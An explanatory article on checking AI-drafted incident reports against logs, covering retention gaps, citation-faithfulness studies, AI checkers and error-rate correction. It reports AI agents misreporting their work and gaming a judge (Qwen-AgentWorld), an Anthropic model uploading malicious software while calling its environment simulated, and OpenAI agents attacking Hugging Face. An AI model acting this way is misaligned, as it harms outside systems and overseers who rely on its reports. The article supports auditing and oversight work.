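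A second fault lasted much longer but did less permanent damage. Office 365 for IT Pros' *New Microsoft Defender Revelation Reopens Troubling Quality Questions* (2026) reports that some Entra sign-ins between 17 February and 17 November 2025 never reached Defender for Cloud Apps, which watches for suspicious activity. Microsoft deployed a fix on 30 November but did not tell customers about the fault until 16 March 2026. Until then, an analyst could have searched Defender, found no suspicious sign-ins and had no reason to doubt the result.

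This time the missing entries were still in Entra, and searches that queried Entra directly were never affected. An analyst can repeat the old Defender searches in Entra if the entries have not expired, but first needs to know which conclusions depended on Defender. The analyst can tell that a conclusion needs rechecking if it was written as "a search of Defender for Cloud Apps for 1 to 14 June found no suspicious sign-ins", but not if it was written only as "no suspicious sign-ins were found".

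### Entries that expired, and logs that nobody kept

Companies are often wrong about which logs they have. In Help Net Security's *Shadow AI incident response begins with logs that may already be gone*, Brandy Wityak of the security company LevelBlue describes responding to incidents in which employees used AI tools without approval. Many times, clients who were asked for their logs replied three days later that they could not find them, or that they had never stored them despite believing they had. Some clients had not been logging certain events at all. A statement such as "we log all outbound traffic" therefore needs checking.

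Wityak says firewall records of connections to AI services are likely to disappear first. These records are often the clearest evidence of what data left the company and when, so without them it can be impossible to check a claim like "no data left the network."

Sophos' *Nowhere, man* (2026) found the same weakness in 661 attacks that the security company handled between November 2024 and October 2025. Missing logs were less common than a lack of multifactor authentication (59% of cases) but more common than unprotected systems (29%). Most often the logs were unavailable, but the number of cases in which they had expired doubled in a year. The main cause was firewalls that kept entries for only seven days by default, or in some cases 24 hours. Most of the organisations had fewer than 1,000 employees, so large companies may do better.

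The median time from the start of an attack to its detection was three days. A firewall that keeps 24 hours of entries has overwritten the first two days of a typical attack by then. One that keeps seven days of entries leaves about four days to save the earliest ones, and only one if the client takes three days to find its logs. Sophos confirmed data theft in 49.8% of its ransomware cases. Including possible thefts raises the figure to 53.9%, and missing firewall logs contributed to the doubt in most of the uncertain cases.

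The European Union's AI Act requires AI systems in its high-risk categories to log events automatically, and mcpblog (2026) gives the minimum retention period as six months. The duty is not yet in force. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that amendments published in July 2026 moved the start date for many high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the new date covers sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter, which contain the logging duties. A checker therefore cannot assume from the Act alone that a company has kept six months of AI logs.

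Six months of logs can also be too little. When Microsoft disclosed the Defender fault, a customer who had kept Entra sign-ins for exactly six months would have had entries going back only to mid-September 2025. That customer could not have recovered seven of the nine affected months.

### When a negative claim can be verified

A checker can mark a claim that something did not happen as supported if all of these conditions hold:

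1. The claim names a kind of event, a system and a period.
2. The system was set to log every event of that kind throughout the period.
3. Heartbeats, sequence numbers or similar evidence show that the logging worked throughout, and the time for late entries has passed.
4. Nothing has removed the entries since, whether by expiry or deletion.
5. The search would have found a matching entry, which a test with planted events can confirm.
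6. Whoever or whatever might have caused the event could not also have suppressed the record.

A checker could verify the claim "Nobody changed the database password again before 02:30" because the database logs every password change, the checker can confirm that the night's log is complete, and the people who can change the password may be unable to alter the log. The checker cannot verify "There were no other problems that night" because "problems" does not specify a kind of event that a log could record.

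American courts apply a looser version of these conditions. The rule against hearsay normally excludes out-of-court statements offered to prove what they assert. US Courts' *Federal Rules of Evidence* makes an exception in Rule 803(6) for records that a business makes as a regular practice, at or near the time of the event, from information provided by someone with knowledge of it. Rule 803(7) also lets a party use the absence of an entry to prove that something did not happen, if the business regularly kept records of such matters and the other side does not show that the source or the circumstances are untrustworthy.

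The reasoning behind Rule 803(7) is close to the idea of a detection probability. *§ 33.11 Absence Of Business Records* quotes the drafters' note, under which a missing entry counts as evidence when it concerns "a matter which would ordinarily be mentioned". The same work cites *United States v. De Georgia*, a 1969 case about a Hertz rental car. The court reasoned that if a business record is "designed to note every transaction of a particular kind" and shows none between two dates, none took place. A database log that keeps only one read in 100 would not meet that description.

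Under Rule 803(7), claim 6 fails because the company kept no regular record of who read customer data. Claim 5 is less clear. The company regularly kept logs from api-3, so it could argue that an entry would have appeared if the server had failed. The other side would answer that the heartbeats are missing too, which is a good reason to doubt that the lack of a failure entry means the server didn't fail.

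The rule covers only whether a court may consider the missing entry, while a checker must also judge how much it proves. In court, the other side can raise doubts about the record, but a checker has to look for them alone. The neighbouring Rule 803(10), on missing public records, is more explicit about searching and requires testimony or a certificate that a "diligent search" failed to find one.

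### Rewriting the two claims

The report can keep both subjects if it states what someone searched and what the search could have found. Claim 5, "api-3 was unaffected", could become:

> The central log contains no entries from api-3, including heartbeats, between 02:05 and 02:30 UTC. It is not known why, or whether the outage affected api-3.

If the load balancer's records are found and show normal replies throughout, the writer could add that api-3 kept answering customers. Calling api-3 "unaffected" would still be an overstatement, because a server can answer some requests from cached data while its database logins fail.

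Claim 6, "Nobody accessed customer data", could become:

A search of the central log for 02:00 to 02:30 UTC, covering the database, the three servers and the alerting system, found no entries for reads of customer data. The database was not set to log such reads, so the search could not have found any.

The second sentence is essential. Without it, a reader would take an empty search for reassurance.

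Claim 6 as originally worded would be hard to verify even with a complete audit log. The service reads customer data all day, so the claim must mean that nobody read it without permission. An intruder who had stolen the service's password would leave entries that look like the service's own. Such a log could support the claim "All reads of the customer table between 02:00 and 02:30 came from api-1, api-2 and api-3", which rules out an intruder connecting from elsewhere but not one who had taken over api-1.

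Admitting that the records are missing may have legal consequences. The European Data Protection Board, which coordinates the EU's privacy regulators, adopted the final version of *Examples regarding Personal Data Breach Notification* in December 2021. Manatt's *EDPB's New Breach Guidelines Present Additional Challenges for Legal & Security Professionals* explains that a company without sufficient logs may have to assume, when it assesses the risk to customers, that someone accessed the data. If the invented company had a security breach under EU law, the missing audit log could therefore lead it to assume that someone accessed the data, which is the opposite of what the model wrote.

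## Checking a report when the model's reasoning was not recorded

Claims 5 and 6 are undetermined because the company's systems kept no record of certain events. Often there is also no record of how the model arrived at its report. Only about one in nine of the coding sessions that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich studied contained any recorded reasoning. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), a paper on overseeing AI systems in use, in May 2026 OpenAI gave customers only summaries of its models' reasoning, and some Anthropic models omitted the reasoning by default.

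A checker can do most of the verification without a record of the model's reasoning, because tracing a claim means comparing it with the log. The missing reasoning matters when someone wants to know where a claim came from or why the model made it.

### Three questions about one claim

A checker can ask three things about a claim in a report:

- Is it true?
- Did the model base it on the record it cites?
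- Why did the model choose that record, or read it in that way?

Claim 4 is that both servers restarted at 02:24. Suppose the report cites the two restart entries, and the company had also given the model the on-call engineer's chat messages, one of which reads "both restarted, 02:24".

The checker can tell whether the claim is true from the log alone, which shows restarts at 02:24:05 and 02:24:50. The verdict would be the same if the engineer had written the sentence or if the model had guessed. Smyth and colleagues likewise judged agents' claims of a complete review without asking what the agents had intended.

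The checker cannot tell from the log whether the model used the restart entries, but the tool-call record can narrow the possibilities. If the entries were not in the model's instructions, and no query returned them before the model wrote the sentence, the model did not use them. If a query did return them, the model may have read the time there or copied it from the chat. The queries and the sentence would be the same either way, so to find out which happened, the checker would have to run the model again with the time changed in one of the two sources.

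It is harder still to find out why a model interpreted the evidence as it did. In claim 5, the model wrote that api-3 was unaffected. It may have mistaken a lack of log entries for a lack of errors, relied on a remark in the chat, or repeated what is usually written in such reports. The tool-call record can rule out some explanations. For example, a model that never searched api-3's log cannot have misread an empty result. Experiments can show which inputs make the claim more likely. Often, several explanations will still fit both the record and the experiments, and recorded reasoning might favour one of them without excluding the rest.

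The company can usually correct the report without settling this. Whatever led the model to write claim 5, the log doesn't support it.

### What tracing needs instead

Tracing works without recorded reasoning if these five conditions hold:

1. The claim is specific enough for a record to contradict it.
2. The raw log survives as it stood.
3. The company kept the model's inputs and its queries, with their results.
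4. The report cites the identifiers of its source records.
5. The model did not write the log and could not change it.

Suppose claim 3 read "The on-call engineer heard of the problem promptly." The log would still show a delay of 5 minutes 41 seconds, but the checker could not call the sentence false without knowing what "promptly" meant. Recorded reasoning would help here, since the model might have written "under two minutes, so promptly". Without that record, the checker should ask for a number.

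If the raw log has expired, the tool-call record may still hold the entries that the model's queries returned, and the checker can compare the report with those. But the checker cannot search for entries the queries missed, such as the deletion of the orders table at 02:19:40. A verdict of "supported" would then mean only that the report agrees with entries selected by the model that wrote it.

Losing the inputs and queries does less damage to the verdicts, because the checker can still compare every claim with the log. But it removes the evidence of what the model did. The verdict on a sentence such as "We reviewed the logs of all three servers" becomes undetermined, and nobody can repeat the drafting under the same conditions. Capturing this material takes care. Kim and colleagues warn that the triggers their software uses to record an agent's actions may miss some tool calls, so the software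 also copies the full transcript. It lists any lines it doesn't recognise instead of silently dropping them.

If a report doesn't include record identifiers, the checker has to find the evidence for each claim. This is easy for a restart but hard for "a login failed at about 02:12", which could match many of the 412 failures. The checker may also choose a different record from the one the model used. Even a precise identifier is weak evidence that the model used that record if other records would also support the claim. *CITECHOICE* (2026), a study of AI search engines, looks at pairs of documents that both support a statement. Either document would be a legitimate citation, so the engine's choice determines which source gets credit.

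Most importantly, the checker needs a record from a system other than the agent that wrote the report. If the agent wrote both the log and the report, agreement between them is not independent evidence that the report is accurate.

### Correct citations to records the model did not use

Readers tend to assume that a cited record both supports the claim and produced it. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, separated these two properties. They studied systems that retrieve documents and then answer a question with citations. In their terms, a citation is correct if the document supports the statement. It is faithful only if three things are true:

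- The document is among those the model retrieved.
- The document supports the statement.
- The document had a causal effect on the statement.

A model asked for the capital of Germany may write "Berlin" from its training and then cite a document that agrees. Wallat and colleagues call this post-rationalisation. The output looks the same as if the model had taken the answer from the document. Some systems always work this way, because they write the answer first and then search for supporting documents. Wallat and colleagues tested a system that writes its citations along with the answer, and found that up to 57% of citations were post-rationalised.

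Khan and Bhuyan (2026) repeated the experiment with a control in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*. A model answered a question from five passages and ended each sentence with one citation. Khan and Bhuyan then copied four words from a sentence into a passage that the model had not cited for it, and ran the model again. In one case, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about Ledger. After they added "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman television episode, the model gave the same answer but cited the plot summary, even though the article about Ledger was still among the passages.

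Some citations might have moved anyway, so Khan and Bhuyan subtract the rate without the added words:

Effect = P(model cites the passage | words added) − P(model cites the passage | words not added)

On questions drawn from Wikipedia, the citation followed the added words in 145 of 1,123 cases (13%), and the control rate was zero. On a set of web passages, the citation followed them in 25 of 864 cases (3%). The control mattered more in another version of the test, which added the words to a passage that the model had already cited for a different sentence. The model cited that passage somewhere in its answer every time without the added words and in 79% to 90% of cases with them, so the high rate can't be attributed to the added words.

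The 13% only approximates the share of citations that the model never used. The added words come from the answer, so the altered passage partly supports it. A citation that does not move may also be unfaithful if the model already knew the answer. The model, Qwen2.5-7B, is also small and old. Khan and Bhuyan tested three versions of it that other researchers had trained to search and answer correctly, and none cited much more faithfully.

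For incident reports, the risk depends on the kind of claim. A model's training data can't include the time api-2 restarted last night, but it may well include dozens of accounts of password rotations causing outages. The model could have based claim 1 on such accounts and attached the rotation entry afterwards as evidence.

An unused citation does more harm when the reader can't judge the cited record. Wallat and colleagues are most concerned about law and medicine, where the documents are complex and a reader may have to trust that the model worked from them properly. A restart entry is a single line that the reader can easily check. If the model took "02:24" from the chat and cited the right entry, claim 4 is still true and the entry still supports it. The problem for the company is future reports, because a model that copies times from the chat will repeat any errors the engineer makes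 there.

### Regenerating the report with altered records

A weak way to test whether a model based a claim on a particular record is to remove the record, have the model write the report again, and see whether the claim disappears. The claim can survive even if the removed record was its source the first time, because the model may find the same fact in another record.

Changing the record and asking again is more informative. In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) take a value, usually a date, that appears in both a model's answer and the passages it was given. They replace it throughout the passages with a false one and repeat the question. If the model gives the false value, it relied on the passages, and if it repeats the original, it relied on memory. They discard cases where it gives neither or both.

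Across six small models, between 1.2% and 15.7% of the answers came from memory. The four larger models cited a passage for these answers nearly as often as for the others, or more often. Abbas and colleagues also tried to tell the two kinds of answer apart with methods that delete passages. Deleting one passage at a time scored only 0.54 to 0.67, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

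Here is how both tests might work on claim 4, with invented results. The company has the model write 20 drafts from each of three sets of inputs and leaves the engineer's chat message unchanged throughout:

| Restart entries in the log | Drafts giving 02:24 | Drafts giving 02:21 | Drafts giving both times or neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 18 | 0 | 2 |
| Removed | 15 | 0 | 5 |
| Changed to 02:21 | 13 | 4 | 3 |

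The second row shows that the model can get the time from somewhere other than the restart entries. The third row shows what the model does when it has both sources, because there they disagree. Thirteen drafts follow the chat and four follow the log. Even in the first row, which is the control, two of the 20 unaltered drafts gave no clear time, so a single altered draft without one would have meant little.

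The company can conclude from these results only that the model probably took the time from the chat. With 20 drafts, the true share that follow the chat could be anywhere from about 41% to 85%. The disagreement itself may also change the model's behaviour, for example by making it favour the engineer when it would otherwise have read the log. And the experiment shows how the model tends to behave, not where it got the time in the one draft the company published.

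Abbas and colleagues ran into several problems that a checker would also face. At first they changed the text of the passages but not the titles. A passage about "2029" could still have the title "2016 Summer Olympics", and a model that read the date there seemed to have used its memory. Correcting this roughly halved the rates. In a server log, the same time may appear in the restart entry, the alerting system and the database's list of connections, so the checker has to change all of them.

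The size of the change also matters. When Abbas and colleagues moved dates by 2 to 5 years, one model did not use the new date in 4.6% of cases, compared with 16.3% when they moved dates by 120 to 200 years. Moving a restart's timestamp by three minutes is therefore a better test than moving it by three hours. In about a quarter of cases, the largest model they tested gave both the altered value and the real one, and objected to the source. Current models are far more capable and may do this more often.

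Checking whether the cited passage supports the claim cannot replace these experiments. Standard software for this check did no better than chance on any of the six models. This was partly due to flaws in the software, because answers that came from memory contradicted the altered passages, and a simple comparison of dates would have revealed this. But with unaltered passages, even a perfect check could not show whether an answer came from the passage or from memory, because the passage would agree with the answer either way.

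*How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) argues that inputs and outputs alone can't establish whether a model used a document, and tests which internal components influence its citations. These tests require the model's weights, which a company using a commercial model does not have. Abbas and colleagues' best automatic detector needs the probability the model assigned to each word, which the leading commercial models don't provide either. Even with these probabilities, fewer than half of the citations the detector flagged were unfaithful.

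### A second derivation from the same records

Instead of testing the first model, the company can have a second person or model work from the raw log without seeing the draft. If that person or model also concludes that both servers restarted at 02:24, the log probably supports that conclusion, though the agreement doesn't show how the first model reached it. Two models may also make the same mistake, especially if they come from the same developer or receive the same misleading extract.

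A fresh copy of the same model can help show whether earlier parts of the work influenced how the model read a record. Anthropic used this method for the incident in which Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software while writing that its surroundings were simulated. It showed separate copies of the model each result from the incident on its own, without the preceding events, and asked whether the result looked like it came from a real system or a simulated one. The copies judged 79% of the results to be real. In its reasoning during the incident, the model had clearly treated only 1% as signs of the real internet, described 72% as part of the simulation, and not discussed the question for the other 27%.

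The comparison is not quite even, because Anthropic asked the copies directly and nobody had asked the original. But that difference can't explain the 72% that the original described as simulated. The model could recognise the evidence but, in context, interpreted it the opposite way.

A checker could try the same thing with claim 1 by giving a fresh copy of the drafting model the log entries from 02:05 to 02:30, without the engineer's chat, and asking for every cause that fits. If the copy lists a network fault and a firewall change alongside the password, something in the original session may have led the model to settle on one cause. The checker should repeat this several times, since one copy may list causes that another leaves out.

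### Links written with the report

It would be easier if the model noted its sources as it wrote. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *TRACER*, trained a model to do so. With each sentence of its answer, it writes a small record of which tool call the evidence came from, which part of the result it used, and how that part supports the sentence. There are three kinds of support, and each calls for a different check. These examples use the invented incident:

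| Kind of support | Sentence | What the checker does |
|---|---|---|
| Quotation | "api-1 restarted at 02:24:05." | Compares it with the entry |
| Compression | "412 logins failed." | Counts the entries again |
| Inference | "The alert took 5 minutes 41 seconds." | Repeats the calculation |

Software then checks that the tool call exists, that the quoted evidence appears in its result, and that the stated kind of support is plausible. A model makes some of these judgements, so they can be wrong. In training, an answer received no reward if any of its links failed these checks. The finished model passed them on 93.6% of a set of questions about images, up from 77.5% before this stage of training.

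To build the training examples, Yu and colleagues also removed each cited piece of evidence and tested whether the answer or its links changed. If neither did, they discarded the example. This filter removes citations that contribute nothing, but also sound ones where a second source supports the same fact. An auditor would not want to use this filter, because two matching logs are better evidence than one.

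Another part of the training rewards the model for citing a larger share of the tool calls it makes. In one example, an earlier version of the model ran a tool that reads text in images but did not cite the result in its answer. After further training, the model skipped that step. In an outage investigation, however, a search of api-3's log is worth making even if it returns nothing. The reward could push a model to report its empty searches, which would be useful, or to stop making them.

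Yu and colleagues acknowledge that these links don't prove that the model used the evidence. The same model writes the sentence and the link, so it could copy a time from the chat and still link to the log. But the links let a checker quickly trace each claim to a specific source and test whether that source supports it.

LEDGER, Kim and colleagues' system, uses a second model to add the links, so it doesn't rely on the working agent's own account. The second model might link "service had recovered" to a restart entry because the two seem related. It might also produce different links on another run, and Kim and colleagues say that researchers still need to test how stable the links are. A missing link could therefore mean a gap in the evidence or an oversight by the second model.

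### When the reasoning was kept

Even a full record of a model's reasoning may not settle why it acted as it did. Anthropic had such records for its security incidents and later withdrew a conclusion it had reached. On July 30, 2026, it reported that the incidents were closer to operational failures than to misbehaviour by the models. Claude appeared to have attacked real systems because it believed they were part of the exercise, and the main evidence was that it had regularly written so in its reasoning.

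In September, Anthropic said it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed "based solely on what Claude said it believed". It had since edited the evidence the model saw at several points in the transcripts and rerun the model from there many times. If Mythos 5 had acted because it thought the internet was simulated, strong signs that the internet was real should have made it stop.

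Signs of a real system mostly did not change the model's behaviour. When the model was about to commit to uploading the malicious software, these signs raised the share of runs in which it wrote that the target might be real from about 11% to 88%, but it went on to act outside its test environment in about 45% of runs either way. Only a line stating outright that the target was a live computer on the public internet stopped it from uploading the software by the original route. Even then, it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing in 22% of runs.

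The model gave inconsistent answers about its beliefs. When Anthropic paused the transcript and asked about real-world harm, the model acknowledged the possibility in 13% of cases. This rose to 27% when the question included a promise to keep the answer private.

Anthropic now attributes the behaviour to biased reasoning and recklessness. But it found no evidence that Mythos 5 knew its reasoning was misleading, and it got only weak results when it tried to read the model's internal state. The experiments show that the stated belief did not control the model's actions in the way Anthropic had first assumed, but they don't fully explain what did.

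The reruns were not exact copies of the incident, because another Claude model made up the responses of the outside systems. Each rerun also started partway through the incident, so the model might simply have continued a pattern it had already begun. Anthropic considers its comparisons between edited and unedited runs more reliable than any single percentage. It still trusts written reasoning and follow-up answers more than its other methods, because researchers have more experience interpreting them.

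In a different incident, an internal research model realised that its target was real and stopped its attack. When Anthropic reran it from nearby points in the transcript, the model kept attacking in most runs. In a report, the sentence "the agent stopped when it recognised the risk" may be accurate about that incident and still mislead readers about what the agent would do next time.

The reversal changed little in the account of events. The tool calls and outside records still showed that Mythos 5 had published the software and that 15 outside systems had installed it. Anthropic had to revise its explanation because the explanation depended on the model's own words.

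Such explanations may become harder to check. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, reports that several of the properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. An OpenAI study described by the Russian business magazine Инк found that models increasingly solve hard problems without writing out their steps in detail.

### Keeping the first draft

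Police forces face a similar problem with reports that AI drafts from body-camera recordings. The recording corresponds to the raw log, and an officer edits and signs the draft. Police1's *AI can write the police report. But who defends it in court?* describes a talk by Eric Atstupenas, a lawyer for Massachusetts police chiefs, who warned that an officer may have to explain in court how each statement got into the report. The model cannot testify, and the officer may not remember which sentences the model wrote.

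California's SB 524, which took effect on January 1, 2026 as section 13663 of the Penal Code, requires police agencies to retain the first AI-generated draft and an audit trail for as long as they keep the official report. The report must also name the AI program and carry the officer's signed verification. Utah requires disclosure and a certificate that the author has reviewed the report for accuracy. The certificate makes someone responsible for the report but doesn't show what that person changed, as a saved first draft would. Some prosecutors have gone further. Prosecutors in King County, Washington, said in September 2024 that they would not accept AI-assisted narratives at all, and prosecutors in Connecticut have imposed a moratorium.

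The law does not require agencies to keep the model's reasoning, and a first draft can't replace it. If a draft describes a suspect as "agitated", it shows that the word came from the model and not from the officer who was there, but not why the model chose it. A defence lawyer can still compare the description with the recording. According to Atstupenas, differences between the draft and the final version could matter a great deal if the draft contained something favourable to the defendant.

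A company can keep its incident drafts in the same way, at almost no cost. Suppose the model's first draft said "There are no log entries from api-3", and a manager edited this to "api-3 was unaffected". Claim 5 would then be the manager's error. Anyone with only the final report would blame the model, and might spend a week rerunning it to find out why it misread the log.

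## Checking by people and by AI models

The log of a large outage can contain millions of entries, so a company that checks many incident reports will probably have an AI model do much of the reading. These models vary widely in how many of the claims that failed they catch. One tested in 2026 caught 87%, and another caught 41%.

### FaithDetector

Yang and colleagues studied how coding agents' reports go wrong, then built a checker called FaithDetector, which runs on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. It receives an agent's complete report and the conversation and tool-call records that preceded it. They withhold everything after the report, because a user's complaint would reveal the errors. FaithDetector picks out the checkable claims, compares each with the records, and labels it faithful or unfaithful with evidence and a reason. Its instructions are based on the kinds of error that users had caught,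 such as overstated success and evidence from the wrong version.

For comparison, Yang and colleagues gave the same model the same reports and records with a plain request: "Can you find any unfaithful claims in the report?" The model could search the records, but it had no list of error types and no set format for its answer. The test covered 2,356 claims, and the counts below follow from the published percentages:

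| | FaithDetector | Plain request |
|---|---|---|
| Unfaithful claims caught, out of 484 | 421 (86.98%) | 289 (59.71%) |
| Unfaithful claims missed | 63 | 195 |
| Faithful claims flagged by mistake, out of 1,872 | 42 | 78 |
| Share of flagged claims that were unfaithful (precision) | 90.93% | 78.75% |

One agent reported building a list with "infinite scroll", which loads more items as the user scrolls down, but its code loaded them only when the user pressed a "Load more" button. FaithDetector caught the difference, but the check using the plain request missed it.

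In one false alarm, FaithDetector flagged a report that the command npm install had created a file called package-lock.json, because the agent had not looked for the file afterwards. The human annotators accepted the claim because the command normally creates this file, and the records showed that the file did not exist beforehand and that the command then succeeded in the same folder. A checker this strict might also reject a claim that restarting api-1 closed its database connections, unless the log recorded them closing. A company can avoid many such alarms by deciding in advance which normal side effects need their own evidence.

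FaithDetector passed 1,893 claims in the test, but 63 of them (3.3%) were unfaithful. If errors were independent, an outage report whose thirty claims all passed would have about a 64% chance of containing at least one unfaithful claim.

FaithDetector's precision would also fall if unfaithful claims were rarer. About one claim in five was unfaithful in this test. If only one in fifty were, FaithDetector would flag about 17 unfaithful claims and 22 faithful ones in every 1,000, so more than half of the claims it flagged would be faithful.

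### A lenient checker

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also used a model to judge whether the log supported agents' claims. To test it, they selected 99 of its verdicts, and a person judged the same claims against the log without seeing what the model had decided:

| | Model: supported | Model: unsupported |
|---|---|---|
| Person: supported | 29 | 7 |
| Person: unsupported | 37 | 26 |

The model marked 67% of the claims as supported, while the person marked 36%. The model rejected only 26 (41%) of the 63 claims that the person rejected. The person rejected more than half of the claims that the model marked as supported.

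The two agreed on 55 of the 99 claims, but some of that agreement would have happened by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Observed agreement is 55 ÷ 99, or 0.556. Two checkers who approved 67% and 36% of claims at random would both approve 24% and both reject 21%, so chance agreement is 0.455. Kappa is therefore (0.556 − 0.455) ÷ (1 − 0.455), or 0.185. A kappa of 0 means agreement is no better than chance, and 1 means it is perfect. Two researchers in Yang and colleagues' study averaged a kappa of 0.757, but on the different task of independently sorting errors into types.

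Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich's system found that 35.3% of all claims, including those settled by simple matching rules, were unsupported. They treat this figure as a lower bound because the model's judgements favoured the agents, and they base no conclusions on it.

### Why the two results differ

FaithDetector probably used a stronger model than Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich did. They name Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, for other steps in their study and may have used it here too. The instructions also matter, since with the same model and records, FaithDetector caught 27 percentage points more of the unfaithful claims than the plain request did. Yang and colleagues caution that their test does not show how much of this gain came from the list of error types. Asking for a verdict on every claim may also have helped, because a model asked to find "any" unfaithful claims can stop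 after the first few.

The checkers were also given different evidence and different claims. FaithDetector had access to the whole conversation and the results of the agent's tool calls, while the lenient checker received a set of candidate actions from the session. The claims left for the lenient checker were also harder to judge, because software had already settled many that named a file or command.

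When deciding the right answers, Yang and colleagues left out claims that the records could not settle, while Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich made their human coder choose between "supported" and "unsupported". In an earlier round that allowed "partial", 77% of the judgements fell into that category, so many of the 99 claims may have been borderline. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their annotations may share errors with FaithDetector, which would make it look more accurate than it is.

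A company therefore cannot assume that its own checker will match either result. Server logs differ from coding sessions, and nobody has tested FaithDetector on outage reports. SLS-Bench's results cannot replace such a test because its judges are not given the log.

### Correcting an error rate for the checker's mistakes

The share of claims that a checker flags is not the share that are false. Some flagged claims are true, and some false claims go unflagged. Let e be the true share of false claims, s the share of false claims that the checker flags, and f the share of true claims that it flags by mistake. The share it flags overall, a, is then:

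a = e × s + (1 − e) × f

Solving for e gives the Rogan–Gladen formula, which epidemiologists use to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test:

e = (a − f) ÷ (s − f)

Suppose a company takes 300 random claims from its incident reports for January to March, and an engineer checks each one against the log. The engineer finds that 50 are false and 250 are true. The AI checker had flagged 30 of the false claims and 10 of the true ones, so s is 0.60 and f is 0.04. Over the rest of the year, the checker flags 540 of 4,500 claims, or 12%. The corrected error rate is:

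(0.12 − 0.04) ÷ (0.60 − 0.04) = 0.143

About 640 of the 4,500 claims are therefore false. The checker caught roughly 390 of them and missed 260. It also flagged about 150 true claims as false.

The correction is only as good as the hand-checked sample. The estimate of s comes from 50 false claims, so its 95% confidence interval runs from 45% to 74%. That uncertainty alone means the corrected error rate could be from about 11% to 19%. The company also has to check a new sample if it changes the drafting model, the checker or the kind of incident it reports on, because any of these could change s and f.

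Figures from another checker cannot replace the sample. With the lenient checker's s of 0.41 and f of 0.19, the formula would give the company an error rate of minus 34%, which is impossible. When s and f are close, as they are here, small mistakes in the inputs also cause large mistakes in the result. If they were equal, the checker would flag true and false claims equally often, so a flag would be no evidence that a claim was false.

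The engineer's sample has to be random and include claims that the AI checker passed. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich drew their 99 claims from each category of verdict, so the catch rate of 41% depends partly on how many they took from each. The person rejected 37 of the 66 claims the model had approved and 26 of the 33 it had flagged. If the model had approved 90% of all claims and the person's rejection rates had stayed the same, it would have caught about 14% of the unsupported ones. A company that samples by verdict can still get a sound estimate if it weights each group by its share of all claims.

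Engineers make mistakes too, so it is worth having two people check at least part of the sample separately. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a pilot study in which two experts independently read reports of AI incidents, and researchers compared eight models with the experts. The tracker already uses AI to sort these reports into categories, and the researchers wanted to know how well models do this and how to improve the process.

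The company can't tell from a corrected total which claims are wrong. In its test, FaithDetector missed 63 false claims, which would still have reached readers. It also raised 42 false alarms, which offset most of those misses, so it flagged 19.7% of the claims, close to the 20.5% that were false.

### When the writer and the checker make the same mistake

If the model that drafted claim 3 used a collection time instead of an event time, a second copy of the model may well make the same mistake and approve the claim. Their agreement would add almost no evidence that the claim is correct, because both copies are prone to the same error.

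Shared mistakes also limit the gain from adding more checkers. If two models each catch 80% of false claims and miss claims independently, together they catch 96%. But suppose both models miss the same 15% of false claims because of a shared misreading, and each misses another 5% separately. Together they catch about 85%, so the second model adds only about 5 percentage points.

Models can also favour text from their own family, a bias called self-preference. Most of the agents in Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich's data ran in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. If the lenient checker was also a Claude model, self-preference could explain some of its leniency. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich planned a comparison with an open-weight model but did not run it. FaithDetector used an OpenAI model to check sessions from the same collection, so most of the work it checked probably came from another developer's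 models.

Using a model from another developer as the checker is a sensible precaution, but the two developers' models may have learned from many of the same accounts of outages. The company can make the check more independent by having ordinary software count log entries and subtract times, and by not showing the second model the draft until it has reached its own conclusions.

A drafting model can also learn what a checker accepts. Yang and colleagues warn that training agents against an imperfect detector could teach them to evade it. They cite a similar case, in which the AI system Qwen-AgentWorld learned to add assurances of success to its predictions. This raised its scores from an AI judge without making the predictions more accurate.

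The model may also become too cautious. If a system such as DeepFaith makes a model rewrite its report until enough claims pass, the model can succeed by deleting the difficult ones. Removing "Nobody accessed customer data" would improve the invented report's score, but readers would no longer learn that the question was open. Yang and colleagues suggest testing a checker on three reports of the same work: one overstated, one accurate and one with too many reservations. A good checker should prefer the accurate one.

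### How METR and Redwood Research used AI to investigate an incident

In July and August 2026, two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating how its agents had attacked Hugging Face. They had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, and 1.2 million entries from a message board the agents had used. Agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the analysis, producing well over a thousand pages. The researchers used roughly $400,000 worth of model time, which OpenAI provided free.

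METR calls these analysis agents "often-unreliable". One left a lot of data out of an early draft of a chart, and the researchers did not notice for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The researchers tried to spot-check the work, but the messages were hard to understand without context, and the agents wrote long reports that often didn't highlight the main findings. METR expects that some errors remain.

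OpenAI had selected the first 285 or so transcripts, and some might have been missing. To check, the researchers drew 100 messages at random from the board and looked for the transcripts of the agents that wrote them. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack, and the researchers could trace only three of those fifteen. OpenAI searched more thoroughly and traced six. After a larger test, OpenAI estimated that the transcripts covered about 30% of the relevant activity. It then provided a set of about 1,200, which overlapped with the first.

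The researchers repeated the test with 100 new messages. An analysis agent found the exact action that produced 93 of them and the likely author of another six. Tracing 99 of 100 messages implies, at 95% confidence, that the agents in the final set wrote at least 95% of all the messages. Parts of some transcripts were missing, so METR estimates that the set captured a little over 90% of the activity on the board. The test was not fully independent, because OpenAI also supplied the message board data and an AI agent did the tracing.

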